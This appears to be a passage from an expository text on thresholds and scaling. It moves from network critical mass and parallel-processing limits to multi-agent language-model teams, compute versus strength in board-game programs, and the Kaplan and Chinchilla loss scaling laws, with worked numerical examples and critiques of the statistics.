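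The data also exclude networks that failed, because only those that succeeded have ten years of revenue to plot. These curves therefore contain no information about the size below which a network fails.

### Critical mass

The economist Jeffrey Rohlfs explained such failures in 1974 with a model of demand for a communications service, and Economides and Himmelberg developed the idea in the 1990s in a study of fax machines. Their explanation adds the decision to join. People join only if the network is worth its price to them, and its value to them depends on how many others have joined.

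In a simple version, let n now stand for the share of the population in the network. People differ in their taste for it, x, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a person with taste x will pay up to x × n. The keenest people join first. When a share n has joined, the least keen member has taste 1 − n and will pay at most

p = n(1 − n)

At a price of 0.16, this equation has two solutions, n = 0.2 and n = 0.8. A third equilibrium is n = 0, because nobody pays to join an empty network.

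To see which states last, suppose everyone decides whether to belong based on the current membership, n. Those with a taste above 0.16/n join or stay, so the next membership is 1 − 0.16/n. From a start of 19 percent, membership falls to 16 percent and then to zero. From 21 percent, it rises to 24, 33, 51 and 69 percent and levels off at 80 percent. The network can therefore settle at zero or 80 percent, with a tipping point at 20 percent.

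In this model the total value to members is n² − n³/2, which is smooth everywhere, including at the threshold. The values at 19 and 21 percent membership are close, 0.033 and 0.039, but a network at 19 percent shrinks while one at 21 percent grows. The threshold comes from the feedback between membership and the decision to join. It also passes the test of withdrawing the input. If a company gives away enough free connections to bring membership to 25 percent and then charges everyone the normal price, the network still grows to 80 percent.

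The model has a second threshold at a price of 0.25, the highest value of n(1 − n), which occurs at n = 0.5. If the price rises slowly from 0.16, membership shrinks slowly from 80 percent to 50 percent, then collapses when the price passes 0.25, and cutting the price back to 0.24 doesn't revive it. If the price instead starts high and falls, no network can exist at 0.26, but one with half the population can exist at 0.25. Economides and Himmelberg call this smallest sustainable size the critical mass, so the term has at least three meanings: half the population here, the tipping point of 0.2, and Metcalfe's break-even size.

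This is the case described at the start that is awkward for forecasters, a flat line followed by a jump. Even as hardware prices fall smoothly, membership can stay at zero for years after a large network has become possible. Past membership doesn't help predict the take-off, though a survey of what people would pay might. The model probably exaggerates how hard it is to start a network, because it assumes that people care equally about everyone else. Twenty colleagues who mostly write to one another can find a network worthwhile even if nobody else uses it. Metcalfe made a similar point about social networks, in which each shared interest has its own critical mass.

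### When scattered links join up

A network can also have a threshold that no one set. In 1960 the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi described what happens when links appear at random between a large number of points. While the average number of links per point is below 1, the points form many small clusters. Once it passes 1, a single cluster, called the giant component, contains a share of the points that doesn't depend on how many there are.

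The reason is a chain of multiplication. Start at one point and follow its links. They lead to c further points on average, those to c² more, and so on. If c is 0.9, the chain dies out after about ten points in all. If c is 1.1, it has a fair chance of never dying out until it has used up a large part of the network. The share S of points in the giant component satisfies

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

because a point is outside the component only if none of its links lead into it. For c = 1.1 the solution is 18 percent, for 1.5 it is 58 percent and for 2 it is 80 percent. With a million points, the largest cluster has a few dozen members at c = 0.5 and about 583,000 at c = 1.5.

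The appearance of the giant component is a phase transition in the strict sense, since the change becomes sharper as the number of points grows. Membership in Rohlfs's model jumps from one level to another at the tipping point, whereas the giant component grows continuously from zero at c = 1. Its growth still starts abruptly, with each extra 0.01 in c just above c = 1 adding about 2 percent of all the points.

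Whether this creates a threshold in the number of users depends on how links form. If everyone has three friends regardless of the network's size, c never changes. If any two users have a 1 in 500 chance of knowing each other, c passes 1 at about 501 users. In real networks, two friends of the same person often know each other, so these exact numbers don't apply. Researchers have also used this mathematics, called percolation theory, to model how neural networks learn skills.

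### Processors that share a job

Machines that work together also interact in pairs, but there the interaction is mostly a cost. The simplest limit on such groups involves no interaction at all. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that some steps of any job have to happen one after another. If a share s of the work is of this kind and N processors split the rest, the speed-up is

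1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

With s = 0.05, ten processors do the job 6.9 times as fast as one, a hundred do it 16.8 times as fast, and a thousand do it 19.6 times as fast. The speedup stays below 20 however many processors are added.

John Gustafson objected to Amdahl's law in 1988 on the grounds that people use a bigger machine to do a bigger job, such as a weather forecast on a finer grid, rather than to finish the same job sooner. Mostly the parallel part of the job grows. If the sequential steps take up 5 percent of the running time on the large machine, a thousand processors do 0.05 + 0.95 × 1,000, or about 950, times as much work as one processor could in the same time. The two laws are consistent, but the returns look poor if the job is held fixed, as Amdahl assumed, and excellent if the running time is held fixed, as Gustafson assumed.

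Neither law allows an extra processor to do harm. Neil Gunther's model from the 1990s does, by adding a cost for every pair of processors that have to keep their data consistent:

speed-up = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

Here *a* measures how much the processors wait for shared resources, and *b* measures the delay from exchanges between each pair of processors. With *b* = 0, the formula is Amdahl's law, and *a* is the share of the work that must be done sequentially. If *b* is above zero, speed rises to a peak at about √((1 − *a*)/*b*) processors and then falls. With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.0001, the speed-up peaks at 14.4 with about 97 processors. With a thousand processors it is only 6.6, slightly less than with ten.

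The term N(N − 1) is Metcalfe's count of connections, but here more connections reduce performance instead of adding value. The curve still has no threshold. It levels off and then declines gradually, and an engineer can estimate where it will peak by fitting a and b to measurements on a few small systems.

### Teams of language-model agents

An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser and reacting to what it finds. Teams of agents could be more like a telephone network than a set of processors if they gave one another ideas. In *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Qian and colleagues (2024) reported a similar effect in networks of GPT-3.5 agents, where an agent at each node revised a piece of work and another on each link criticised it. As the number of nodes rose from 1 to 64, average quality on four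 benchmarks rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. They compared this pattern to the emergent abilities of large models and suggested 16 nodes as a sensible size.

There are reasons to doubt that anything special happens in the middle of that curve. It has four adjustable constants fitted to seven team sizes, and its horizontal axis is logarithmic. The length of the agents' output grew 7.5 times between 1 and 16 nodes, and Qian and colleagues report that longer output does better on some of their metrics. The axis counts nodes but not critics. A fully connected network of 64 nodes has 2,016 links, each with a critic, and therefore 2,080 agents, so the computing required rises roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Networks with randomly removed links scored higher on average than fully connected ones and took about half the time.

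*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams across 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. Both had the same total number of tokens, an average of 4,800 per attempt, so that neither could gain an advantage by using more. On average, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents, but results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from 35 to 63 percent, because its members could study news, company filings and operations at the same time. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 percent. A single agent crafted a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting. A team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, and used up its tokens on messages about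 work that only the third agent needed to do.

Kim and colleagues' best-known result is that coordination stops paying once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. The figure comes from a regression in which the effect of adding agents, in standardised units, is

0.040 − 0.236 × (single-agent success)

This reaches zero at 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which they convert to a success rate of about 45 percent. The 45 percent is therefore a break-even point on a straight line, like the break-even size of a network, and nothing abrupt happens there. The estimate is also imprecise. The 0.040 has a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, and that uncertainty alone could put the crossing point anywhere from −0.31 to 0.66 on the standardised scale. The 0.236 is not statistically significant once the analysis allows for the results coming from only six benchmarks. And since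 teams had almost no effect on average, a straight line should cross zero near the average single-agent score of 47 percent.

The rule fit 15 of 16 further comparisons, on software repair and command-line tasks. Each comparison used only 20 tasks, however, so a lucky run by the single agent could both raise its score above 45 percent and make the team look worse. One exception was a set of office tasks on which single agents succeeded 63 percent of the time, and teams that debated among themselves still did 6 percent better. The general tendency for teams to help less when one agent is already good is more believable than the exact threshold of 45 percent. Whether a task splits into independent parts seems to matter more than how well a single agent does.

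Team size had a milder effect. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and was lower at nine, as in Gunther's model. Kim and colleagues also fitted the number of turns taken by a team of n agents to (n + 0.5)^1.724, so doubling a large team would multiply its turns by about 3.3. That exponent is as suspect as the slopes fitted to Grosch's law, because the fit pools different kinds of team. Three agents that did not communicate took 11 turns on average and three that debated took 26, so part of the exponent reflects how the teams were organised rather than their size. The result is also limited by the fixed budget, which resembles the fixed job in Amdahl's law. A company that gives each extra agent its own budget and takes on a larger project is closer to the case Gustafson described. The models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also a year or more old.

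Later work has looked at why extra agents add so little. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure how many independent opinions a team really contains. If any two agents' answers have a correlation of r, then N agents are worth

N / (1 + r(N − 1))

independent ones. This is Amdahl's law again, with correlation in place of the sequential share, and the ceiling is 1/r. In teams of up to 30 copies of a small model, debate left the equivalent of about 1.2 independent answers on multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on hard arithmetic problems. Without debate, the arithmetic teams reached about 6. Agents did correct some of their mistakes when they saw others' answers, but agents that merely reconsidered their own answers, or saw answers to unrelated questions, improved about as much. Mixing different models raised the ceiling, while changing how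 the agents communicated did not.

The curve is at least predictable, since constants fitted to teams of up to five agents predicted the results for teams of 7 to 30 with an average error of 12 percent or less. Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and the agents all answered the same question. A team that divides a project into parts doesn't need independent opinions in the same way. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li and Gu, 2026) also found diminishing returns and eventual declines in teams of identical agents, and attributed the declines more to the burden of coordination than to the length of the text each agent had to read.

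Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications. The total number of tokens rose with every increase in team size, but the number per agent was lowest at about eight agents, which they call the optimal team size. The total matters more to a customer, who wants one working application and pays for all the tokens. The average per agent can fall simply because the fixed number of tokens used to read the instructions is divided among more agents. This part of the experiment did not measure quality, so on its evidence alone a single agent is the cheapest choice.

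## Computing power and playing strength in chess, Go and Hex

Board games make it easy to measure the returns to compute, because every game has a result and many programs play better if they calculate for longer. A typical program looks ahead through possible moves and replies and estimates how good each resulting position is. A ply is one move by one player. If each side always has ten moves to choose from, looking four plies ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six plies ahead means examining a million.

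### The Elo rating

The Elo system gives every player a number, and the gap between two numbers predicts the result. If a draw counts as half a win, player A's expected score against player B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A player who is 100 points ahead should score 64 percent, one who is 200 points ahead 76 percent, and one who is 400 points ahead 91 percent. Only gaps matter. Adding 1,000 points to every rating changes no prediction, and ratings from separate groups of players are hard to compare.

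The Elo scale is already logarithmic. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) uses an equivalent formula that gives each player a strength γ and makes player A's expected score against player B γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B). The rating is then 400 × log₁₀ γ, so a 400-point difference corresponds to ten times the strength. If a program gains 200 points for every tenfold increase in compute, its rating grows logarithmically with compute, while its strength, measured from the same games, follows a power law with exponent 200/400, or 0.5.

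### Searching deeper in chess

In 1982 Ken Thompson reported an experiment with Belle, then the world champion among chess computers. He played copies of Belle against each other that differed only in how many plies they searched. From three plies to eight, each extra ply added an average of 246 rating points. In a second experiment, with Joe Condon, the average gain from four plies to nine was 217 points. An estimate from that period was that each extra ply took about 5.5 times as much computation, so the first result is equivalent to roughly 100 points per doubling of compute.

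But each pair of copies played only 20 games. If the deeper copy scores 75 percent over 20 games, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rating gap runs from about 40 to 480 points, which is too wide to show whether the gains were shrinking. In *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, Heinz (2000) estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games, and played 14,650 games between copies of the commercial program Fritz 6.

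| Depths compared (plies) | Rating gain | Share of draws | Wins per loss for the deeper copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 159 | 31% | 4.2 |
| 8 against 7 | 137 | 40% | 4.4 |
| 10 against 9 | 112 | 48% | 4.1 |
| 12 against 11 | 84 | 52% | 3.0 |

The gain per ply roughly halved as search depth increased, partly because of how draws are scored. The deeper copy lost about as often at every depth, but it won less often and drew more, and each draw pulls the expected score towards 50 percent. Among games with a winner, its advantage did not shrink until the last match.

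Draws are an even bigger problem with today's programs. The developers of Stockfish, a leading chess program, give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is clearly better, yet the formula puts it only 60 points ahead. The gap also depends on the opening positions. In one-minute games reported in *Useful data*, a collection of Stockfish test results, version 17 was 72 points ahead of version 14 with one set of openings and 164 points ahead with another set designed to produce fewer draws.

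A ply is also a poor unit of compute, because modern programs skip most moves and need less extra work for each further ply as they search deeper. Gains also shrink in tests that vary the time limit instead, which avoid this problem. Giving Stockfish eight times as much thinking time raised its rating by about 390 points in ten-second games and 218 in one-minute games. The returns to search in chess therefore diminish, even in rating points, but by less than the raw ratings suggest.

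### The same pattern in weather, proteins and oil

In 1999 Theo Claasen, the chief technology officer of Philips Semiconductors, proposed that the usefulness of a technology grows as the logarithm of its technical power. Under Claasen's law, the exponential progress described by Moore's law produces only steady gains for users.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tested a similar idea in five fields. (The first author is Neil Thompson of MIT, not Belle's Ken Thompson.) They collected records of performance and compute, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute.

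| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation explained by compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein structure prediction | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| BP's exploratory offshore drilling | 33 | success rate up 43 percentage points | 85% |

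In all five, steady gains required exponentially growing compute. The reason is easiest to see in weather forecasting, where forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks. Halving the blocks' size in all three dimensions takes eight times as much calculation. Three-day forecasts were off by an average of 5.8°F in 1972 and 3.0°F in 2017, while the weather service's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017.

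The percentages in the last column overstate what compute did by itself. Compute was the only input in these regressions, so its share also includes the effect of any other improvement over the same years. Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that compute's share includes the new algorithms needed to exploit it. As evidence that compute causes progress, they cite engineers' experiments, such as letting a forecast that normally runs for one hour run for two to see whether a machine twice as fast would help. These experiments are good evidence that compute helps, but they don't show that 88 percent of the progress in chess came from it. Thompson and colleagues also cite an estimate that a modern chess program could have matched world champion Garry Kasparov on a home computer from 1994. Stockfish has kept improving through software too. In one-minute games, version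 14 needs about 16 times as much time to match version 17.

The oil result is the weakest. BP's compute grew by about 70 percent a year, which at the fitted rate adds 10 percentage points to its drilling success rate annually. The same regression estimates that the success rate falls by 14 points a year as the easy wells run out. The two effects are hard to separate because compute rose almost steadily with time. The protein result rests on only five systems, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers the researchers checked reported their compute.

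Thompson and colleagues contrast their finding with the power laws that economists usually assume. For chess and Go, the contrast depends on how strength is measured. If it is measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, a gain of 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute is a power law with an exponent of 0.6, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by four. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law to the ratings themselves and got an exponent of 0.05. This exponent means little, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would change it without changing the result of any game.

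### Training on Hex boards of different sizes

These chess and Go figures measure how fast a computer calculates during a game. Programs that learn also use compute in training. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied both uses in Hex. In this game, two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Hex can be played on a board of any size, so Jones could vary its difficulty.

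Jones used AlphaZero, a method from Google DeepMind in which a neural network suggests moves, a search improves on them, and the network learns from the resulting games against itself. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved copies of them during training. He set the rating of perfect play to zero and recorded the best rating any network reached with each amount of training compute.

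On every board, networks trained with less than a certain amount of compute played no better than chance. Above that threshold, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points until the networks reached perfect play. At that rate, a player with twice its opponent's training compute should win about 70 percent of games, which Jones rounds to two thirds. He had wondered whether playing strength would jump suddenly, perhaps when a network learned a key idea, but he found no such jumps.

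The first bend is the kind of threshold that worries forecasters, but it moved regularly with board size. Jones says the compute at which it occurred rose fourfold with each step up in size, although his fitted lines imply about twofold. The compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step, so a 9 × 9 board needed about 118,000 times as much as a 3 × 3 board. Curves fitted to small boards predicted the curves for larger ones, and the predictions improved with each board added. If a series of easier problems exists, it can therefore be used to predict a threshold that is not visible in a single problem.

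Jones also varied how much the finished networks searched during play. On the 9 × 9 board, ten times the training compute could replace about 15 times the search without loss of strength, until no search was left to remove. He had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength. His explanation for the near-equal exchange is that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them.

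Neumann and Gros trained similar networks on two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. In both, strength grew as the 0.55 power of training compute, or about 220 Elo points for each tenfold increase. In Connect Four, it did not level off until it was within ten points of a perfect player. The slope is less than half the one Jones found, and Neumann and Gros could not tell whether the games or the design of the networks caused the difference.

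### When larger networks play worse

Playing strength scaled smoothly in Hex, Connect Four and Pentago, but not in checkers or Oware, a game in which players capture seeds. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained networks on both games and found that ratings rose steadily with network size up to a point, then abruptly began to fall. In Oware, the ratings did not stop rising because the networks had reached perfect play, since networks trained with other settings reached higher ratings.

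The likely cause is the way these games end. In Oware and checkers the board empties, so the same few endings recur often, whereas in Connect Four the board fills up in so many possible ways that any one final position is rare. AlphaZero networks learn common positions best. In Oware, small networks had no capacity to spare for the endings, but large ones learned them well and became worse at openings. The loss outweighed the gain, because even a search without a network can handle a nearly empty board.

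During training, the largest Oware network first improved at early positions and later got worse at them, while it kept improving at late ones. Neumann and Gros suggest that the network forgot endings less easily because their outcomes are already settled, while the value of an opening changes as the network's own play changes. This explanation is tentative, and removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem. The reversal comes from the system rather than the scoring, and there was no sign of it in the rising part of the curve.

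### Crossing the human range

The most famous apparent threshold in games is the day a program beats the world champion. It seems sudden partly because of the match format. Chess programs gained about 38 rating points a year, according to Thompson and colleagues. At that pace, a program takes just over five years to go from 100 points behind the champion to 100 points ahead, and its expected score in a single game rises from 36 to 64 percent. In a match of 25 games without draws, its chance of winning rises from 7 to 93 percent over the same period. A title match is therefore a metric threshold, and it becomes sharper as the number of games increases.

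| Date | Program | Program's rating | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's chess program | about 800 | a beginner, about 800 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue (chess) | uncertain | Kasparov, 2795 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 (chess) | 2902 | Kasparov, 2851 |
| 2020 | highest-rated chess program | 3558 | highest human rating, 2882 |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo Fan (Go) | 3144 | beat the European champion |
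| March 2016 | AlphaGo Lee (Go) | 3739 | beat Lee Sedol, a leading professional |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 5185 | over 1,500 points above the best human |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years, from 1957 to 2006, to cross the range of human performance. Deep Blue won its match in 1997, nine years before any program's rating passed the highest human rating, but winning a short match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall. The 49-year figure is approximate because the starting rating of 800 comes from a chart without a source.

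Go programs also took a long time to cross the human range. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that they had passed beginners by 1987 and passed the best humans in 2017. Progress was fast only at the end. The ratings in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), a summary of DeepMind's research, imply a gain of about 600 points in the five months between the first two AlphaGo matches. That gain would have taken seven years at the average rate since the 1970s of 84 points a year, although the two figures come from different rating scales.

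Faster growth in compute explains much of why Go programs ordinarily improved faster than chess programs. The compute used by chess programs grew by 38 percent a year, which predicts a gain of 34 points a year at 242 points for each tenfold increase in compute. In Go, compute grew by 95 percent a year, which predicts a gain of about 71 points. Both predictions are a little below the actual average gains.

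The final leap in Go also needed new methods. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, because the programs could not make good use of them. A new search method in 2006 changed that, and programmers began to use deep neural networks in late 2014. Large companies then paid for far more hardware. Leading programs competed on two-core laptops at an event in November 2014, but less than a year later AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. The increase in processors alone was about 600-fold, which would add nearly 700 points at the average rate. In chess, spending on hardware rose over a longer period, peaked with Deep Blue and then fell.

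Forecasters who ignored the trend in Go were badly wrong. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at the game. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated from the programs' past progress and predicted that they would pass the best humans in about four years, which was a year or two too early.

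## Language-model loss and training compute

Researchers measure how much training compute improves a language model by the model's loss on text outside its training data, since there is no opponent for it to beat. Almost any improvement in prediction lowers the loss a little, so the loss is well suited to finding smooth trends.

### The first measurements

In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues studied how the error of neural networks on new examples falls as the training set grows, in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*. According to *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), the error followed a power law plus a constant over many orders of magnitude. Other researchers had proposed that formula in 1994.

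Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended this work to model size and compute. They collected 20 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to, about 23 billion tokens in all, and trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. Compute came from a simple estimate. For each token, a model does about 2 FLOP per parameter to make its prediction and about 4 more to work out how to adjust its parameters. A model with N parameters trained on D tokens therefore needs

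C ≈ 6ND

They found three power laws, each of which holds when nothing else limits the model.

| Limiting quantity | Loss falls as | Effect of doubling the quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | N^−0.076 | loss 5.1% lower |
| Training tokens | D^−0.095 | loss 6.4% lower |
| Compute, divided in the best way | C^−0.050 | loss 3.4% lower |

The compute trend held across eight powers of ten. The shape of the network had little effect on loss, and a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell in parallel. The one conspicuous bump in the compute curve came at a tiny scale, where the best networks changed from one layer to two. Kaplan and colleagues left the one-layer networks out of their fit.

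Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and text. The best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, so with ten times the compute, the model should be 5.4 times as large and trained on only 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this seems to contradict the exponents for loss, since doubling the data lowers the loss more than doubling the parameters does. But the data exponent describes models that run short of text. For models with plenty of fresh text, Kaplan and colleagues used a formula based on the number of training steps. The steps term had an exponent of 0.76, so it shrank quickly, and training for longer soon did little to lower the loss.

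### Chinchilla

Developers then built much larger models but still trained them on about 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested whether this was a good use of compute. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* estimated the best way to divide compute between model size and training data using three methods. The first trained each size of model for four different lengths and found which run had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. The second fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones got too little training. The third fitted a formula to all the results. The best model size grew as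 compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, each should increase about 3.2 times.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested this advice at full scale by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss on every part of a large collection of test texts, and it correctly answered 67.6 percent of the exam questions in the MMLU benchmark, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. The change in model size and training data may not explain all of the improvement, because Chinchilla also had a better training algorithm and its larger training set was more likely to contain some of the test text.

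### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and Kaplan's mainly to the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each training step. A model does best if this rate falls to a low level just as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model and treated losses from partway through training as the results of shorter runs. The learning rate was still too high at those points, so short runs looked worse than they should have. Many of Kaplan's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann's had more than 500 million.

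Later work found a simpler cause: the two groups counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in the model's vocabulary, because the trends looked cleaner without it. Hoffmann and colleagues included it. The choice matters because the table holds most of a small model's parameters but a very small share of a large one's.

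For example, suppose a two-layer network has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an embedding table that stores a list of numbers for each token. With 64 numbers per token, the table has 3.2 million parameters and the rest of the network has about 0.1 million. With 2,048 numbers per token, the table has 102 million and the rest has 101 million. The parameter count therefore grows about 1,000-fold excluding the table, but only about 60-fold including it.

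Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced both results with two-layer networks of this kind, without changing the learning-rate schedule. When they left the table out of the parameter count, the best model size grew as C^0.74, close to Kaplan's result. When they included it, parameters and tokens grew at nearly the same rate, as in Hoffmann's. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what to count as model size, although they accept that the schedule may matter more in deeper networks.

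### The formula, with a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss at the end of training.
- E is the floor, the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue.
- A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, N.
- B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens, D.

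The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Chinchilla has N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion. N^0.34 is about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. D^0.28 is about 2,520, so the data term is 410.7/2,520, or 0.163. Adding the floor, E, gives a loss of 1.94. With ten times the compute, and N and D increased by the same factor, the loss falls to 1.86.

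| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 10 times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| 100 times Chinchilla's compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

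Gopher's size term is smaller than Chinchilla's, but its data term is much larger, which is why it did worse. Using ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers the total loss by only 4 percent but lowers the part above the floor, E, by 29 percent, so how impressive the gain looks depends on E.

### What the replication corrected

The formula also gives the best division of compute. Substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

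a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

For Chinchilla, the left side is 0.34 × 0.083, or 0.028, and the right side is 0.28 × 0.163, or 0.046. By the Chinchilla paper's own formula, the model was therefore too large and had too little training text. The fitted formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter at this scale, whereas Chinchilla used 20 and the paper's other two methods also gave about 20.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. They didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed 245 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and excluded five outliers. The published constants fitted these data badly for two reasons. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data term by about 13 percent for a typical run. The fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over all the runs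 instead of adding them up. One of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed this second mistake, which also explains the original paper's implausibly narrow confidence interval for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

Their corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. With these values, the two sides of the equation above are almost equal for Chinchilla, and the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, which supports the original advice.

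The predicted losses also change, to 1.97 for Chinchilla, 1.92 for ten times its compute and 1.89 for a hundred times. Both sets of constants describe the same experiments, but the gap between their predictions grows from 0.04 for Chinchilla to 0.07 at a hundred times its compute, and would reach 0.13 with unlimited compute.

The best division between model size and training data minimises only training compute. With the new constants, a model half Chinchilla's size would reach the same loss after 3.6 trillion tokens, using about 30 percent more training compute. It would take about half as much compute to run, so a developer with many users might well prefer it.

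### The floor and the shape of the curve

Nobody has measured the floor directly. Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.03 for their value of E, but that assumes the formula is right. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that the entropy of natural language, which E is supposed to represent, has no precise definition, because no known process generates the text. In their experiments, which used different text and small networks with a context of only 100 tokens, the fitted floor was 2.80. The loss per token also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so values of E from different studies aren't directly comparable.

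The floor strongly affects the other constants. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the losses of six Pythia models with and without it. Leaving it out nearly halved the exponent and made the average squared error almost ten times as large. The floor also makes the curve bend on logarithmic axes, where a power law alone would be a straight line. With Hoffmann's published constants and an equal division of compute, the slope changes as follows.

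| Tenfold increase in compute, starting from | Average slope |
|---|---|
| 6 × 10^17 FLOP | −0.076 |
| 6 × 10^19 FLOP | −0.050 |
| 6 × 10^23 FLOP (Chinchilla) | −0.016 |

The middle row falls within the range of Kaplan's experiments, and its slope is exactly Kaplan's. The exact match is partly luck, since the two studies used different text. But it shows that a gentle curve can look straight over a limited range, and that extending the straight line beyond that range can give large errors. Kaplan's exponent predicts that increasing compute to ten times Chinchilla's would reduce loss by 11 percent, about three times the reduction that Hoffmann's formula predicts.

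Kaplan and colleagues knew that their line had to bend. They advised increasing training text so slowly with compute that the data law would allow the loss to fall only as about C^−0.03, while the compute law predicted a faster fall of C^−0.05. The two predictions crossed at roughly 9 × 10^23 FLOP and a loss of 1.7, though Kaplan and colleagues warned that the crossing point could be ten times higher or lower. They suggested that models might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. Two years later, Chinchilla used about two thirds of that compute. The two laws conflicted largely because the data grew so slowly. If text grows as C^0.5, the data law allows the loss to fall as C^−0.048, nearly as fast as the compute law predicts.

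Hoffmann and colleagues' results also have a bend that their formula lacks. Straight lines fitted to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of their best runs gave different forecasts, and Hoffmann and colleagues suggested that the best models at large budgets might be even smaller than they had estimated. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the reconstructed data fit much better if each model size has its own curve, with data exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. The fit is better partly because separate curves have many more constants to adjust. A flexible fit using a small neural network, without assuming Hoffmann's formula, still gave nearly equal growth of parameters and tokens.

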